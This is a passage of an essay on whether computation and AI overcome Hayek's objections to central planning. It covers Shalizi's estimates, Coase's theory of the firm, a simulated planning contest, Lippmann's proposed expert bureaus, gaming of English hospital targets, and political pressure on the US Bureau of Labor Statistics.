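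Supercomputers passed 10^18 operations a second in 2022, roughly ten million times the speed of a good desktop in 2012. The last column of the table gives a new estimate for such a machine. It assumes that the desktop needed three minutes to handle 12 million quantities, instead of the one second that Shalizi generously allowed.

| Locations | Quantities to decide | Shalizi's one-second desktop | Supercomputer (10^18 operations a second) |
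|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second | far less than a second |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years | 1 week |
| 1,000,000 | 12 trillion | 32 trillion years | 570 million years |

The estimate of a week is optimistic because it assumes that the work divides perfectly among the machine's processors. The method also takes its growth rate from a worst-case guarantee but its starting point from real software, which runs far faster than the guarantee requires. Reading the formula as an exact count of operations, with an error of one in a million, would give about 80 billion years for the thousand locations on the same supercomputer. However, Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved in 2019 that an exponent of about 2.37 is possible. A problem a thousand times as large would then take 13 million times as long, instead of 30 billion. Shalizi's argument is therefore better evidence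 that adding detail greatly increases computing time than that any particular plan is infeasible to compute.

He also considered whether planners could save time by computing only the prices and letting firms trade at them. As far as anyone knew, this was no easier than computing the whole plan. Splitting the economy into separate problems would be much faster, but the parts are not separate, because they all compete for the same workers. He pointed out that a computer that plans its own part and ignores the others behaves very much like a firm.

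Faster machines would help less with two other difficulties that Shalizi raised. One is fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even if it is half empty, and planners cannot order half a flight. Linear programming assumes they can, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every problem with such costs quickly. Markets also handle fixed costs badly, because these costs tend to produce monopolies.

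The other problem is deciding what to maximise. The ministry described above wanted only railways, but a real plan has to weigh railways against bread, nappies and towels. Kantorovich let the planners fix the proportions, say three nappies to every towel, and then make as much as possible, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Neurath wanted the people's representatives to choose among whole plans. Shalizi objects that the representatives could realistically debate only summaries, so the office that filled in the details would make many of the choices about who gets what.

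### Walmart, Amazon and the size of firms

Large companies already plan a great deal. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), took this as evidence that planning works on the scale of a national economy. Walmart's head office and its software decide which stores get a lorryload of nappies, without the stores bidding against each other, and Amazon runs its warehouses in a similar way. Phillips and Rozworski contrasted this with Sears, an American retailer whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, split it into dozens of competing units. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, although it had been losing ground to Walmart long before Lampert arrived.

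In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market costs money, because people must find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job. Suppose a supermarket pays a haulier £500 a trip and spends another £50 on finding him and negotiating. It should run its own lorries if they would cost £530 a trip, but not £570. As a firm takes on more tasks, its managers make more mistakes, and the cost of doing one more task itself rises. Coase concluded that a firm grows until that cost equals the cost of buying the same work from outside.

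The haulier's £500 is a market price, and the £530 depends on market prices for diesel, lorries and drivers. Walmart's planners start with the figures that Mises said a socialist ministry would lack. If Walmart took over the whole economy, it would have to replace these market prices with shadow prices, which would require the enormous calculation that Shalizi described and all the data for it.

Boettke adds that a company has owners who can decide its purpose, whereas a society has no single ranking of aims. Shalizi, who is no admirer of free markets, agrees that firms can plan because profit gives them an objective that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". Phillips and Rozworski show that one organisation can direct an enormous flow of goods without internal markets, but not that it could do so if there were no markets outside it.

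Coase's theory sets no fixed limit on firm size. He noted that an invention such as the telephone can lower both the cost of running a firm and the cost of using a market, so firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. Economists who write about AI now disagree on the same question.

### A simulated contest

In June 2026, Fernández Salguero compared a planner with two kinds of market in the same simulated economies, each with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner's figures for consumer demand had an average error of about 3 per cent. It also had a table of how much each industry needed from every other, which it used to set output, giving priority to essential goods. In the first market, firms adjusted output to expected profits, and prices rose or fell with shortages and surpluses over ten rounds. The second market had steadier prices and larger reserve supplies. A score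 combined eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and administrative cost.

The planner easily beat both markets. In the five economies used as the final test, it averaged 0.110, against 0.313 for the ordinary market and 0.270 for the market with reserves (lower is better). It also won in all ten earlier economies and in a hundred more.

Fernández Salguero then explained why this proves so little. The program assigned each firm to an industry at random, so the expected number of industries without any firm was

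150 × (149/150)^140 ≈ 59

In the economy he examined, 61 industries had no firms, and none could enter however high prices rose. The score counted everything the planner produced as available to consumers, including coal that the steelworks would need. It also set the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The simulation did not test the "polycentric" planning in the paper's title, in which many centres share authority, because it had no regional bodies making their own decisions.

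The simulation's most serious flaw as a test of Hayek's argument is that the planner starts with the table. The planner is also given every industry's capacity and the regions' hidden information, with some error added to the latter. Nobody in the simulation invents a product or a cheaper method. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the model is "not yet a common discovery problem". The simulation does confirm that planning 150 industries takes little computing, which Cockshott and Cottrell's arithmetic had already made very likely.

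### Machines that learn skills nobody can state

Computers in Lange's day followed explicit instructions, so they could use a skill only if somebody could spell it out. Modern AI systems learn from examples, and Ide and Talamàs argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) that this lets the systems acquire what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An expert can use her skill only during her working hours, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as it has computing power for. The system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store the skill in a form that machines can use but people cannot read.

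In Ide and Talamàs's model, each person has a level of knowledge and each problem a level of difficulty. People solve the problems they know how to solve and pass harder ones to someone who knows more, which takes up that person's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore do the routine work, and experts handle the exceptions. AI as good as an ordinary worker takes over routine work and moves some people into solving harder problems, while AI as good as an expert moves some experts back into routine work. Total output is higher if AI can work alone than if it can only advise, although the least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that only advises.

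The model's results follow from its assumption that AI can hold tacit knowledge, so they are not evidence that AI has learned any particular skill. Its firms compete and buy computing power at a market price, which makes it a model of a market economy with AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) applies the idea directly to Hayek. The principle behind their argument, given in their workshop slides, is to keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek left decisions to the man on the spot because that person's knowledge could not be passed on to a central planner. AI could change this by turning local skill into something a company can own and move, and by letting head office process far more information. Suppose a café manager knows from experience how many pastries to bake on a wet Monday. If a system learns this from her sales records, head office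 can set the number instead of leaving it to her.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they judge the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power. But their predictions could all come true without bringing an economy any closer to a single plan, because even a chain with ten thousand cafés buys its flour and coffee at market prices and can lose customers to a rival.

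Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also give local businesses the skills of a head office. Much of a café chain's tacit knowledge is at head office, in marketing and managing suppliers. If AI gives the owner of one café the same abilities, she may not need the chain. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and he doubts that a model of head offices and local managers supports conclusions about command economies. Together the two papers apply Coase's point about the telephone to AI, but neither shows whether the centralizing or the decentralizing effect will be larger.

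Boettke quotes Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, as saying in 2016 that big data would make it possible "to finally achieve a planned economy". Boettke calls this sort of hope technosocialism and thinks it confuses calculation with computation. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) states Mises's problem in computational form, as the question of whether some allocation in a given economy achieves a given goal. In Boettke's view, such a question leaves out the main difficulty, because much of the knowledge needed to describe the economy arises only as people compete.

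Boettke also compares the market to football, which computers play badly, and contrasts it with chess, where the rules are fixed. This argument is weaker because what machines do badly changes from year to year, and Ide and Talamàs already list coding and research among the jobs AI performs. Boettke's claim about knowledge that does not yet exist is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

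### Hayek's five claims after AI

The claim that there is too much information to collect has weakened the most. The inventory Hayek said planners would need, covering every lathe and every batch of goods, was absurd in 1935, but firms now keep many such records anyway, and AI can read those that exist only as invoices, emails or photographs. Computers can easily balance a plan for billions of items, but whether they can easily find the best plan depends on how much detail planners want.

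AI also weakens the claim about delay, because a system can read a report from the quay and reply within seconds. A ministry would lose that advantage if it waited for a committee to approve each reply.

Totals used to leave out details because somebody had to decide beforehand what to record. Now an official can keep a photograph of steel that lay by the sea all winter and have AI examine it for rust later, when a new job makes the rust important. But a photograph doesn't show whether the steel will crack when bent, so somebody still has to think of testing it. Hayek's point still holds for details that nobody has recorded.

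AI has made the largest difference to the claim about skill. When the 500 foremen each ask for a new bearing and there are only 200, a system trained on past requests, and on which machines then failed, could estimate which hunches to act on, even though no foreman can explain his. This works only where someone has recorded the outcomes and where the past resembles the present, so it would not help planners with a new kind of machine.

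The system also depends on the foremen continuing to use their judgement. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) models the danger to society as a whole if people stop using theirs. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice tailored to the individual gives them less reason to make that effort, so the shared stock of knowledge can shrink. MIT's summary gives the example of an investor who stops studying the market because an AI tells her what to buy. If the foremen stopped looking at their machines because the planning board decided everything, the board would eventually run out of new examples to learn from.

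The claim about discovery holds up best, though AI weakens part of it. The baker in the earlier example cut her costs only when a rival threatened to ruin her. An AI system might find the better arrangement of ovens by simulation, without a rival. It could not learn by simulation whether people would give up something else for a new kind of bread, because they may not know until they have tasted it and seen the price. A planning board could run trials in real shops. But to discover as much as competition does, it would have to let many people try things it thought foolish and keep control of enough resources to do so, which would make its planning less central.

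AI doesn't make people honest, either. Shalizi observed that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners, and a factory director with his own AI system could produce a much more convincing false report.

In practice, shippers, bakers and factory directors would have AI as well as the planner, which would make the economy harder to plan than the comparison so far assumes. Goldfarb expects one person with AI to do work that used to take whole departments. If people then made ten times as many products, planning would take about 3,200 times as much arithmetic, based on the growth rate in Shalizi's estimate. People would also change their plans more often, so a report that once stayed accurate for a week might be wrong within an hour. A government could avoid this by keeping capable AI for itself, but it would then lose whatever others might have discovered with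 it.

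## Lippmann's plan for independent bureaus of experts

The planners in all these schemes collect facts so they can give orders. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann proposed separating the two jobs by setting up intelligence bureaus to inform government departments, cities, firms and unions.

### Acting on pictures

Lippmann opened the book with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. It had no telegraph cable, and the mail steamer came once every sixty days. When the steamer arrived in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. Until then they had treated one another as friends. Lippmann thought people in Europe had been in much the same position, though only for days or hours. In late July, manufacturers all over the world were still making goods they would never be able to ship.

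Lippmann argued that people respond to a picture of the world, which he called a "pseudo-environment", but their actions take effect in the real world. Hayek's pewter maker doesn't need an accurate picture of the tin mines, because when tin is scarce, its higher price leads him to use less. A voter judging a treaty or a steel strike has no price to go by and depends mostly on newspapers.

Lippmann thought that a newspaper could report exactly only what some institution had already recorded, so he did not put most of the blame for poor news on dishonest editors. A reporter can check at the county clerk's office that John Smith has gone bankrupt, but there are a hundred ways to explain why. When workers went on strike, papers described the walkout and the inconvenience to readers, and often left out what the dispute was about, because nobody had established facts about pay and output that both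 sides accepted. Even a perfect newspaper would get about half an hour of a reader's day, far too little to turn him into the omnicompetent citizen. Lippmann concluded that institutions had to keep better records of their own work, and that better news would follow.

### A bureau in every department

Executives who could not get through their mail had already begun to look for somebody to mark the important sentences, then to summarise the reports, and then to turn the figures into coloured charts. Social scientists had gained little from this demand. They usually learned of decisions afterwards, from speeches, tax schedules and reports that officials had compiled for other purposes. Lippmann compared them to medical researchers who could rarely enter a hospital and had to work from the stories of people who had been ill. He wanted experts to prepare the facts before a decision and to compare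 them with the decision afterwards.

Lippmann suggested a permanent bureau for each of the ten departments then in the Cabinet, modeled on the State Department's Division of Far Eastern Affairs. In his view, a good Secretary of State wants his experts to tell him what different groups of Chinese, Japanese and Russians think of Japanese policy in China and what those groups are likely to do, not whether the experts themselves like the policy. Lippmann had once met an American ambassador who reported to Washington only what would cheer people up.

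Lippmann thought a bureau's experts would see the facts more clearly than congressmen, even though their minds would be no better, because they would work full time on one department, with its records in front of them, and would have nothing to gain from one decision rather than another. Once an expert cares too much about the outcome, he wrote, he "begins to see what he wishes to see". He therefore wanted investigators and the officials who carried out policy to have different heads, separate recruitment and, if possible, separate funds.

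Lippmann thought a bureau's independence would depend on its money, its staff's job security and its access to facts. The money might come from a trust fund under a federal charter, with a supplement tied for some years to its department's budget. Congress could end this arrangement by openly repealing the charter, but not by quietly cutting the bureau's funds. Staff would hold their posts for life, with pensions and sabbatical years, and could be dismissed only after a trial by professional colleagues. The bureau would have the right to examine all papers and question any official or outsider. It could also propose better ways of keeping accounts, and appeal to Congress if the department refused. Lippmann hoped that Congress, once it could see what a department was doing, would stop passing minutely detailed laws out of distrust.

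Lippmann did not expect expertise to make people behave well. He argued that the subtler the facts behind a decision, the more "irresponsible power" an expert has, because fewer people can check him. Experts would enjoy that power and be tempted to pass on only the facts they thought appropriate, until they had in effect taken over the decision. "They will tend, in short, to become a bureaucracy", he wrote. He could also imagine the bureaus creating too much paperwork, with seven copies of every document and forms returned because they were filled in with the wrong colour of ink.

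Lippmann called the separation of investigators from executives the only institutional safeguard. It would stop experts from giving orders, but they could still leave things out of the typed sheet an executive used to make a decision. His proposal to open the bureaus' material to the country's scholars offered better protection, because they could look for omissions. He would have withheld only a few diplomatic and military secrets. He also wanted people to move regularly between the bureaus and the universities.

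Lippmann's plan left the problem of who selects the experts, which Hayek later raised. University teachers would help to train and recruit the staff, and only colleagues could try staff members for misconduct, so experts would largely choose and judge one another. This would protect an honest statistician from an angry politician, but it would give outsiders little protection against a mistake that the whole profession shares.

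### Shared measures, separate decisions

The War Department and the Post Office both bought lumber and hired carpenters. Lippmann wanted them to keep buying separately, because he thought a single purchasing office might mean "cumbersome over-centralization", but to use the same measure for the same things. If the Post Office then paid $40 for a load of lumber and the War Department paid $52 (invented figures), somebody at the War Department would have to explain the difference.

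Lippmann called such comparative measures "index numbers", using the term more loosely than statisticians do. He thought the right ones would let a government set up useful competition between schools, factories, ships or whole cities. People already compete for whatever is easiest to see, such as money and applause. Someone urged to outdo his neighbour in social service, unlike someone urged to make more profit, doesn't know what to aim at. If somebody found a way to measure the service, people could compete at that too.

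A central clearing house would connect the bureaus. For example, the State Department might need to know how large Mexico's oil reserves were, who owned the land and how much oil the navy's new warships would burn. The answers were probably scattered through five departments, and under the existing system a private secretary would telephone other private secretaries until many unintelligible reports arrived. Under Lippmann's plan, the State Department's own bureau could get the facts from the clearing house and arrange them to suit the decision.

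Lippmann wanted the centre to decide little, which readers who remember him as an advocate of rule by experts often miss. His remedies included "the decentralization of decision" and comparable records that would help separate decisions fit together. New York, Yonkers and Jersey City shared problems of health and transport, but he did not think one office could manage them all. He wanted the cities' officials to begin by looking at the same facts. He also saw an advantage in having 48 states and 2,400 cities, because each could try things on a small scale and the others could learn from the results.

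Lippmann centralises measurement but leaves decisions spread out. Hayek also leaves decisions spread out, but he doubts that the measurements contain what matters most. The cheaper lumber might be damp or arrive a month late, and a table of prices per load leaves that out, just as a total for steel leaves out the grades. Under a central plan, such an omission leads directly to a wrong order. It matters less in Lippmann's scheme, because the buyer at the War Department has his own knowledge as well as the table. He can disregard the Post Office's lower price if he remembers that its lumber was damp, though he loses this advantage if his superiors start judging him by the table.

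### Judge Gary and Mr. Foster

Lippmann imagined a dispute in the steel industry to show how a bureau might help the public. He borrowed the names of Elbert Gary, the head of US Steel, and William Z. Foster, an organiser of the 1919 steel strike. Both sides issue manifestos full of high ideals, and the public can't tell who is right. Lippmann thought the public should insist only that the two sides meet under a neutral chairman, with experts from the company, the union and the Department of Labor available.

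Gary says that his men are well paid, then recounts the history of Russia from Peter the Great to the murder of the Tsar. Foster says that the men are exploited, then recounts the history of human emancipation from Jesus to Abraham Lincoln. The chairman calls for the wage tables. Foster then narrows his claim to the men in groups C, M and X, who he says do not earn a living wage. Gary says that they do. The chairman compares their wages with the government's figures for prices and household budgets, and rules that group X can meet an average budget but groups C and M cannot.

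Gary objects that the official budget is too high, and Foster that it is too low. The chairman refuses to discuss their objections and refers them to a standing committee of the intelligence bureaus. Gary then says that higher wages would ruin the company. When he is asked to produce his books, he replies that they are private. The chairman tells the public that groups C and M earn less than the official minimum living wage, and that Gary will not raise their pay for reasons he refuses to state.

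Lippmann did not expect either man to change his mind, but he thought the procedure would help everyone else, who might otherwise have taken sides over Russia or Lincoln. It also fits his view that outsiders can notice when one side will not show its books, even though they cannot work out a steelworker's proper wage.

His experts have more influence over the decision than he admits, however. Some invented weekly wages and budgets show why:

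| Group | Weekly wage | Gary's budget, $21 | Official budget, $30 | Foster's budget, $36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $26 | enough | too little | too little |
| M | $22 | enough | too little | too little |
| X | $33 | enough | enough | too little |

Nobody disputes the wages, so the ruling depends entirely on the budget. Whoever drew up the budget had to decide whether a family needs a doctor, a newspaper or a second pair of boots, which is partly a judgement about how people ought to live. Lippmann's chairman sends that question to a committee of experts, who would settle the most contested point in the dispute even though they are supposed to have no part in the decision. The philosopher John Dewey later objected that experts cannot know what people need unless people can tell them.

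Lippmann hoped that industry's records would one day be independent even of directors and shareholders, in which case Gary could not have kept his company's books private. But those books, like the accounts of Lange's managers, would record only past spending, and whether higher wages would ruin the company depends partly on ways of saving money that nobody has tried yet. Still, the two men's argument narrows from the whole of history to a household budget, which a voter can at least follow.

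### Hayek's Nobel lecture

Hayek shared the 1974 Nobel prize in economics with the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. In his *Banquet speech* (1974), he said that, if asked, he would have advised against creating the prize, because he thought it gave economists too much authority with politicians, journalists and the public. In a passage that the historian Bruce Caldwell quotes in Niemietz's collection, he saw no reason why a laureate should be "omnicompetent on all problems of society". Lippmann had also used the word "omnicompetent", for the imaginary voter. Hayek also suggested in the speech, half-seriously, that laureates should swear an oath of humility, promising never to exceed the limits of their competence in public.

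The next day Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, explained why he distrusted experts who imitated physicists. Hayek said that physicists can generally measure whatever their theories treat as important, but people who study society often treat something as important because it happens to be measurable.

Hayek took his example from the inflation of the time. Economists had good figures for total spending and total employment, which tended to rise and fall together, so many advised governments to keep employment high by keeping spending high. Hayek thought widespread unemployment usually arose because workers were in the wrong places for what people wanted to buy, and relative wages and prices kept them there. Suppose 1,000 shipbuilders are out of work while hospitals cannot fill 1,000 posts for nurses. Total demand for labour equals total supply, so the totals don't show the problem.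 Nobody can measure how far wages are from the level that would correct it, because nobody knows that level. A false theory may therefore have better "scientific" evidence than a true one.

Hayek thought more statistics would not solve this, because society is an example of what the mathematician Warren Weaver called organised complexity. An insurer can predict how many of a million customers will die next year without knowing anything about each one. But the result of a ball game between well-matched players depends on how particular people respond to one another, so an observer could predict it only by knowing each player's attention, perceptions and physical state at every moment. Without those facts, he can predict only a pattern, such as which moves the players will and will not make. Hayek therefore wanted policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather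 than craftsmen, who shape a thing directly.

If Hayek is right, a bureau will tend to report what it can count, and the executive who reads its one typed sheet will forget the rest. The more scientific the sheet looks, the less likely he is to ask what is missing. Hayek added that a false belief in such knowledge also does political harm, because it leads people to give some authority new powers of coercion.

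The objection has a weakness, because Hayek admitted that nobody could test his own explanation of unemployment statistically. His listeners had to accept it on general reasoning, while he asked them to distrust a rival explanation that statistics supported. Anyone could use the same argument to dismiss an inconvenient statistic. Hayek did insist that predictions of patterns can turn out false, but they rule out much less than predictions of specific events.

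Lippmann would also have accepted some of the lecture. In his last chapter he wrote that reason gives little practical guidance in politics except where totals are so large that individual peculiarities cancel out. He warned that situations often change before anyone has understood them. But he mostly wanted descriptions from the bureaus. A bureau can find out what the men in group M earn without a theory of unemployment. Such findings also break up the misleading total "labour" by showing that some groups can live on their wages and others can't.

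Lippmann could add that measurement sometimes corrects a bias. He wrote that infant death rates often fell after officials published comparative figures, because voters and councillors had not been thinking about those babies before. The figures made them as visible "as if the babies had elected an alderman". Lippmann offered no data, and a fall that follows publication may have other causes. But the example shows that something very important and easy to count can still be widely ignored. A city health department also has no market price to consult, so if it stops counting deaths, it will probably rely on anecdotes and the loudest complaints.

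This is a good answer for figures used only to inform people. Lippmann also wanted his index numbers to be used, to some extent, to reward and punish people, and the answer is a poor one for that purpose.

### Targets in English hospitals

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began to publish an annual star rating for each health care organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of organisations that did badly were publicly shamed and could be sacked. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. The system also closely resembled the competition that Lippmann had wanted among schools and among factories.

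The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 per cent until the target began to count towards their star ratings. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

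Bevan and Hood then collected evidence that people had met some of the targets by other means. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In one kind of corrected record, times were spread fairly smoothly until a sudden spike just under eight minutes, and very few were just over eight. Some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances outside so that the four hours allowed in A&E did not start until staff were ready. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of patients left A&E within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey remembered leaving within that time. Faulty memory probably does not explain the whole 19-point gap.

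Lippmann would have objected that the hospitals supplied much of the data on which the government judged them, because he wanted recorders who did not care whether the hospital succeeded. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically checked the figures, a gap they called an "audit hole", and observed that ministers had little reason to look for bad news about their own policy. They recommended independent audits of the data, in-person visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when. Most of these recommendations fit Lippmann's argument in *Public Opinion*, so the false ambulance times support his safeguards more than they count against his bureaus.

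An eye clinic at one large hospital is a harder case for Lippmann's plan. The target covered only the wait for a first appointment, so the hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. An independent recorder would have correctly confirmed that new patients were being seen on time, but the harm was to follow-up patients, whom the target left out. Hayek's objection applies fully here, because a doctor's sense that a particular patient must not wait is harder to define and count than a first appointment.

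Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. Later research examined the four-hour target. The NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours, and later 95 per cent. Unusually many patients left A&E just before the four-hour limit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used this bunching to estimate how long the affected patients would have stayed without the target. They found that the target shortened these patients' stays by 21 minutes, though doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more people to hospital. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, which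 amounted to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

A peak just before four hours could mean that clerks had altered the times or that doctors had worked faster. Death figures help show whether care improved, because a hospital cannot easily record a dead patient as alive. They suggest that a crude target did a lot of good despite plenty of gaming. Hayek's lecture gives no reason to expect that. The extra admissions may have saved some of the lives, so quicker treatment need not account for the whole effect.

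Hospitals can also do well on a measure while the worst cases get worse. Suppose hospital A deals with 96 of its 100 patients within four hours and the other four wait 14 hours each. Hospital B deals with 90 of its 100 within four hours, and the other ten wait five hours each. Hospital A does better on the four-hour measure, although its longest waits are nearly three times as long. Something like this has happened nationally. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending and does not run hospitals, reviewed emergency care in September 2026. *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the office found slow improvement on the four-hour target, while the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since Covid. The target may not be to blame, since hospitals may have been too full to admit people. But anyone who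 watched only the four-hour figure would have thought that emergency care was improving. The office was able to report the rise in long waits because it had access to the other figures and no stake in the target.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs and measures wages and prices, but makes no decisions about them. It is a close modern counterpart to Lippmann's bureaus, though it covers the whole economy and each of his would have covered one department. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's head, Erika McEntarfer, after it reported weak job growth in July and sharply reduced its estimates for the previous two months. He accused her of rigging the figures but offered no evidence.

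Such revisions are routine. The bureau publishes a first estimate before all employers have replied to its survey, and corrects it as more replies arrive. It could avoid large revisions by waiting, but people would then have to decide without any recent figure. The bureau faces the same delay that Hayek thought would defeat a planner, and deals with it by publishing early and correcting its errors later. In this case, its head lost her job because of the correction.

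Events since then have tested each of Lippmann's protections. McEntarfer had a fixed term of office, but the president could dismiss her without a hearing by her colleagues. The bureau also depends on the annual budgets that Lippmann had warned against. According to Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, it had been poorly funded for years under both parties. In 2025 it cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. More than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 also stopped it from collecting facts, and for the first time it could not publish a month's unemployment rate. The trust fund Lippmann suggested for a minimum staff might have prevented that gap.

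In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate what the dismissal cost. An index that counts newspaper articles mentioning uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply between the week before the dismissal and the week that began that day. Earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy implied that a rise of this size would reduce output by roughly $20 billion. The bureau's annual budget was $704 million, so they put the benefit of public trust at about $25 for every dollar of the budget.

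They acknowledge that the figure is rough. The weak jobs report came out on the day of the dismissal, and Trump had ordered new tariffs the day before, so some of the uncertainty probably had other causes. The ratio divides the estimated damage from one event by a year's budget, so it doesn't mean that another dollar for the bureau would bring in $25. Groshen ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, so she is not a disinterested judge of its value.

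Bloom and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by an association of business economists, in which 95 per cent of the businesses that replied said that government data were important to the analysis behind their decisions. Firms that employ economists are more likely than most to use statistics, and a shipper looking for cargo may never open a government report. But the result suggests that many of the decision-makers whom Hayek wanted to leave free find shared figures useful in addition to prices and their own knowledge, which is the arrangement Lippmann had in mind.

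Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015. Mutikani reports that there has been no evidence of manipulation in the meantime. Under an acting head, the career staff kept reporting unwelcome numbers, including job losses in several months and, a few hours before the vote, the largest downward revisions since those that led Trump to fire McEntarfer. Matsumoto promised that the career staff would have to approve any change of method.

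Federal statisticians' own jobs are now less secure. The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, and Groshen fears that this will include statisticians, although they produce figures rather than make policy. Lippmann's rule that experts could be dismissed only after a trial by their colleagues would protect them, and would have made it much harder to remove McEntarfer on an accusation without evidence. It would also make it hard for anyone outside the profession to remove an honest statistician who was bad at the job.

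## Lippmann's narrower claims for experts in 1925

*The phantom public* (Lippmann, 1925), published three years after *Public Opinion*, gave Lippmann's intelligence bureaus little more than a paragraph and a footnote. He still thought that governments, companies and unions needed "fact-finding agencies", because without them even the people running an affair could not understand their own part of it. But he no longer expected the findings to help ordinary citizens much. Railways already published their accounts, and hardly anyone read them except some executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' representatives. He thought that even if radio let ordinary people see and hear everything that was happening, they would choose the Prince of Wales over the Geological Survey.

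Even Lippmann, who watched public affairs for a living, could not find time to form an opinion worth having on every question. A civics textbook he had been reading covered everything from city sewers to Indian opium in five hundred pages, but gave students no way to decide whether to spend Thursday thinking about the Brooklyn subways or the Manchurian railway. Many voters had apparently given up. By Lippmann's figures, turnout in presidential elections fell from 81 per cent of eligible voters in 1896 to 52 per cent in 1920. The drop is weaker evidence of voters giving up than it looks, because 1920 was the first presidential election in which women throughout the country could vote, and many did not yet do so.

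### Insiders and outsiders

Lippmann rejected the ideal of the omnicompetent citizen and instead distinguished between insiders, who take part in a particular affair and understand it, and outsiders, who are everyone else. In a railway strike, the farmers who send their crops by rail are outsiders. When Congress debates a tariff on farm goods, the railwaymen may be the outsiders. "The public" therefore has no fixed membership, which is why he called it a phantom. Insiders decide better, even if they are no cleverer than other people, because they are in a position to understand the matter and act on it. He thought this explained why excellent car manufacturers and scientists so often talk nonsense about politics.

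Lippmann considered officials outsiders to most of what they govern. An official may understand a dispute better than a commuter reading headlines on the train, but is still "external" to it. Lippmann wanted officials to help the parties reach a settlement, and thought they became heavy-handed and stupid when they imposed one of their own.

By 1925, Lippmann doubted that the world's work could get done unless people pursued their private interests and contributed the "direct inner knowledge" they gained by doing so. He had treated a stake in the outcome as a source of bias in 1922, but he now saw it as a source of knowledge as well.

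### Wheat or corn

Most of what happens in a society never comes before the public. A farmer chooses between planting wheat and corn, and a mechanic decides whether to work in the Pennsylvania or the Erie railway workshops and whether to buy a Ford or a piano. Lippmann wrote that these choices "are in their cumulative mass the government of society".

The mechanic is also supposed to have an opinion on how the government should regulate all the country's railways, but he can do little about it except mark a ballot. Someone who builds a house makes a hundred decisions and sees the result of each, while a voter makes one mark, waits a year or two, and decides whether to mark the same column again. A genius and an idiot may make the same mark for quite different reasons, and the count doesn't record those reasons. Lippmann therefore called a vote a promise of support, not an expression of anyone's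 thoughts, and he called an election a substitute for civil war.

Colin-Jaeger reads the passage about the farmer and the mechanic as a claim about subjective knowledge that nobody could pass to a central office. That reading would bring the passage very close to Hayek, but Colin-Jaeger's quotation omits the next sentence. Lippmann went on to say that people may make such choices from ignorant or enlightened opinions, or by accident. In every case the alternatives are few and concrete, and they "lead to a definite, visible result". A mechanic who takes the wrong job finds out within weeks. The passage is mainly about how people discover their mistakes, and it does not depend on their knowing much beforehand.

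### Distant rulers

Lippmann came closer to Hayek when he wrote about central power. He argued that decision-makers in capitals and head offices are remote from both the people they govern and the facts. Their view of the whole hides the variety of particular interests, so they tend to govern by abstractions. Their clerks handle "immense stacks of paper" and rarely deal with things or people. The more widely a rule applies, the less it can allow for special circumstances. He quoted a French education minister who boasted that, since it was three o'clock, every third-grade pupil in France was composing a Latin verse.

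Hayek later made much the same complaint about planners who work from totals, but Lippmann was at least as worried about consent as about information. He argued that people far away can't be seriously consulted about a rule, so the rule has to rest on force. He also thought that rulers lose sight of the details, while the people they rule see a few details vividly and mistake "a local prejudice for a universal truth".

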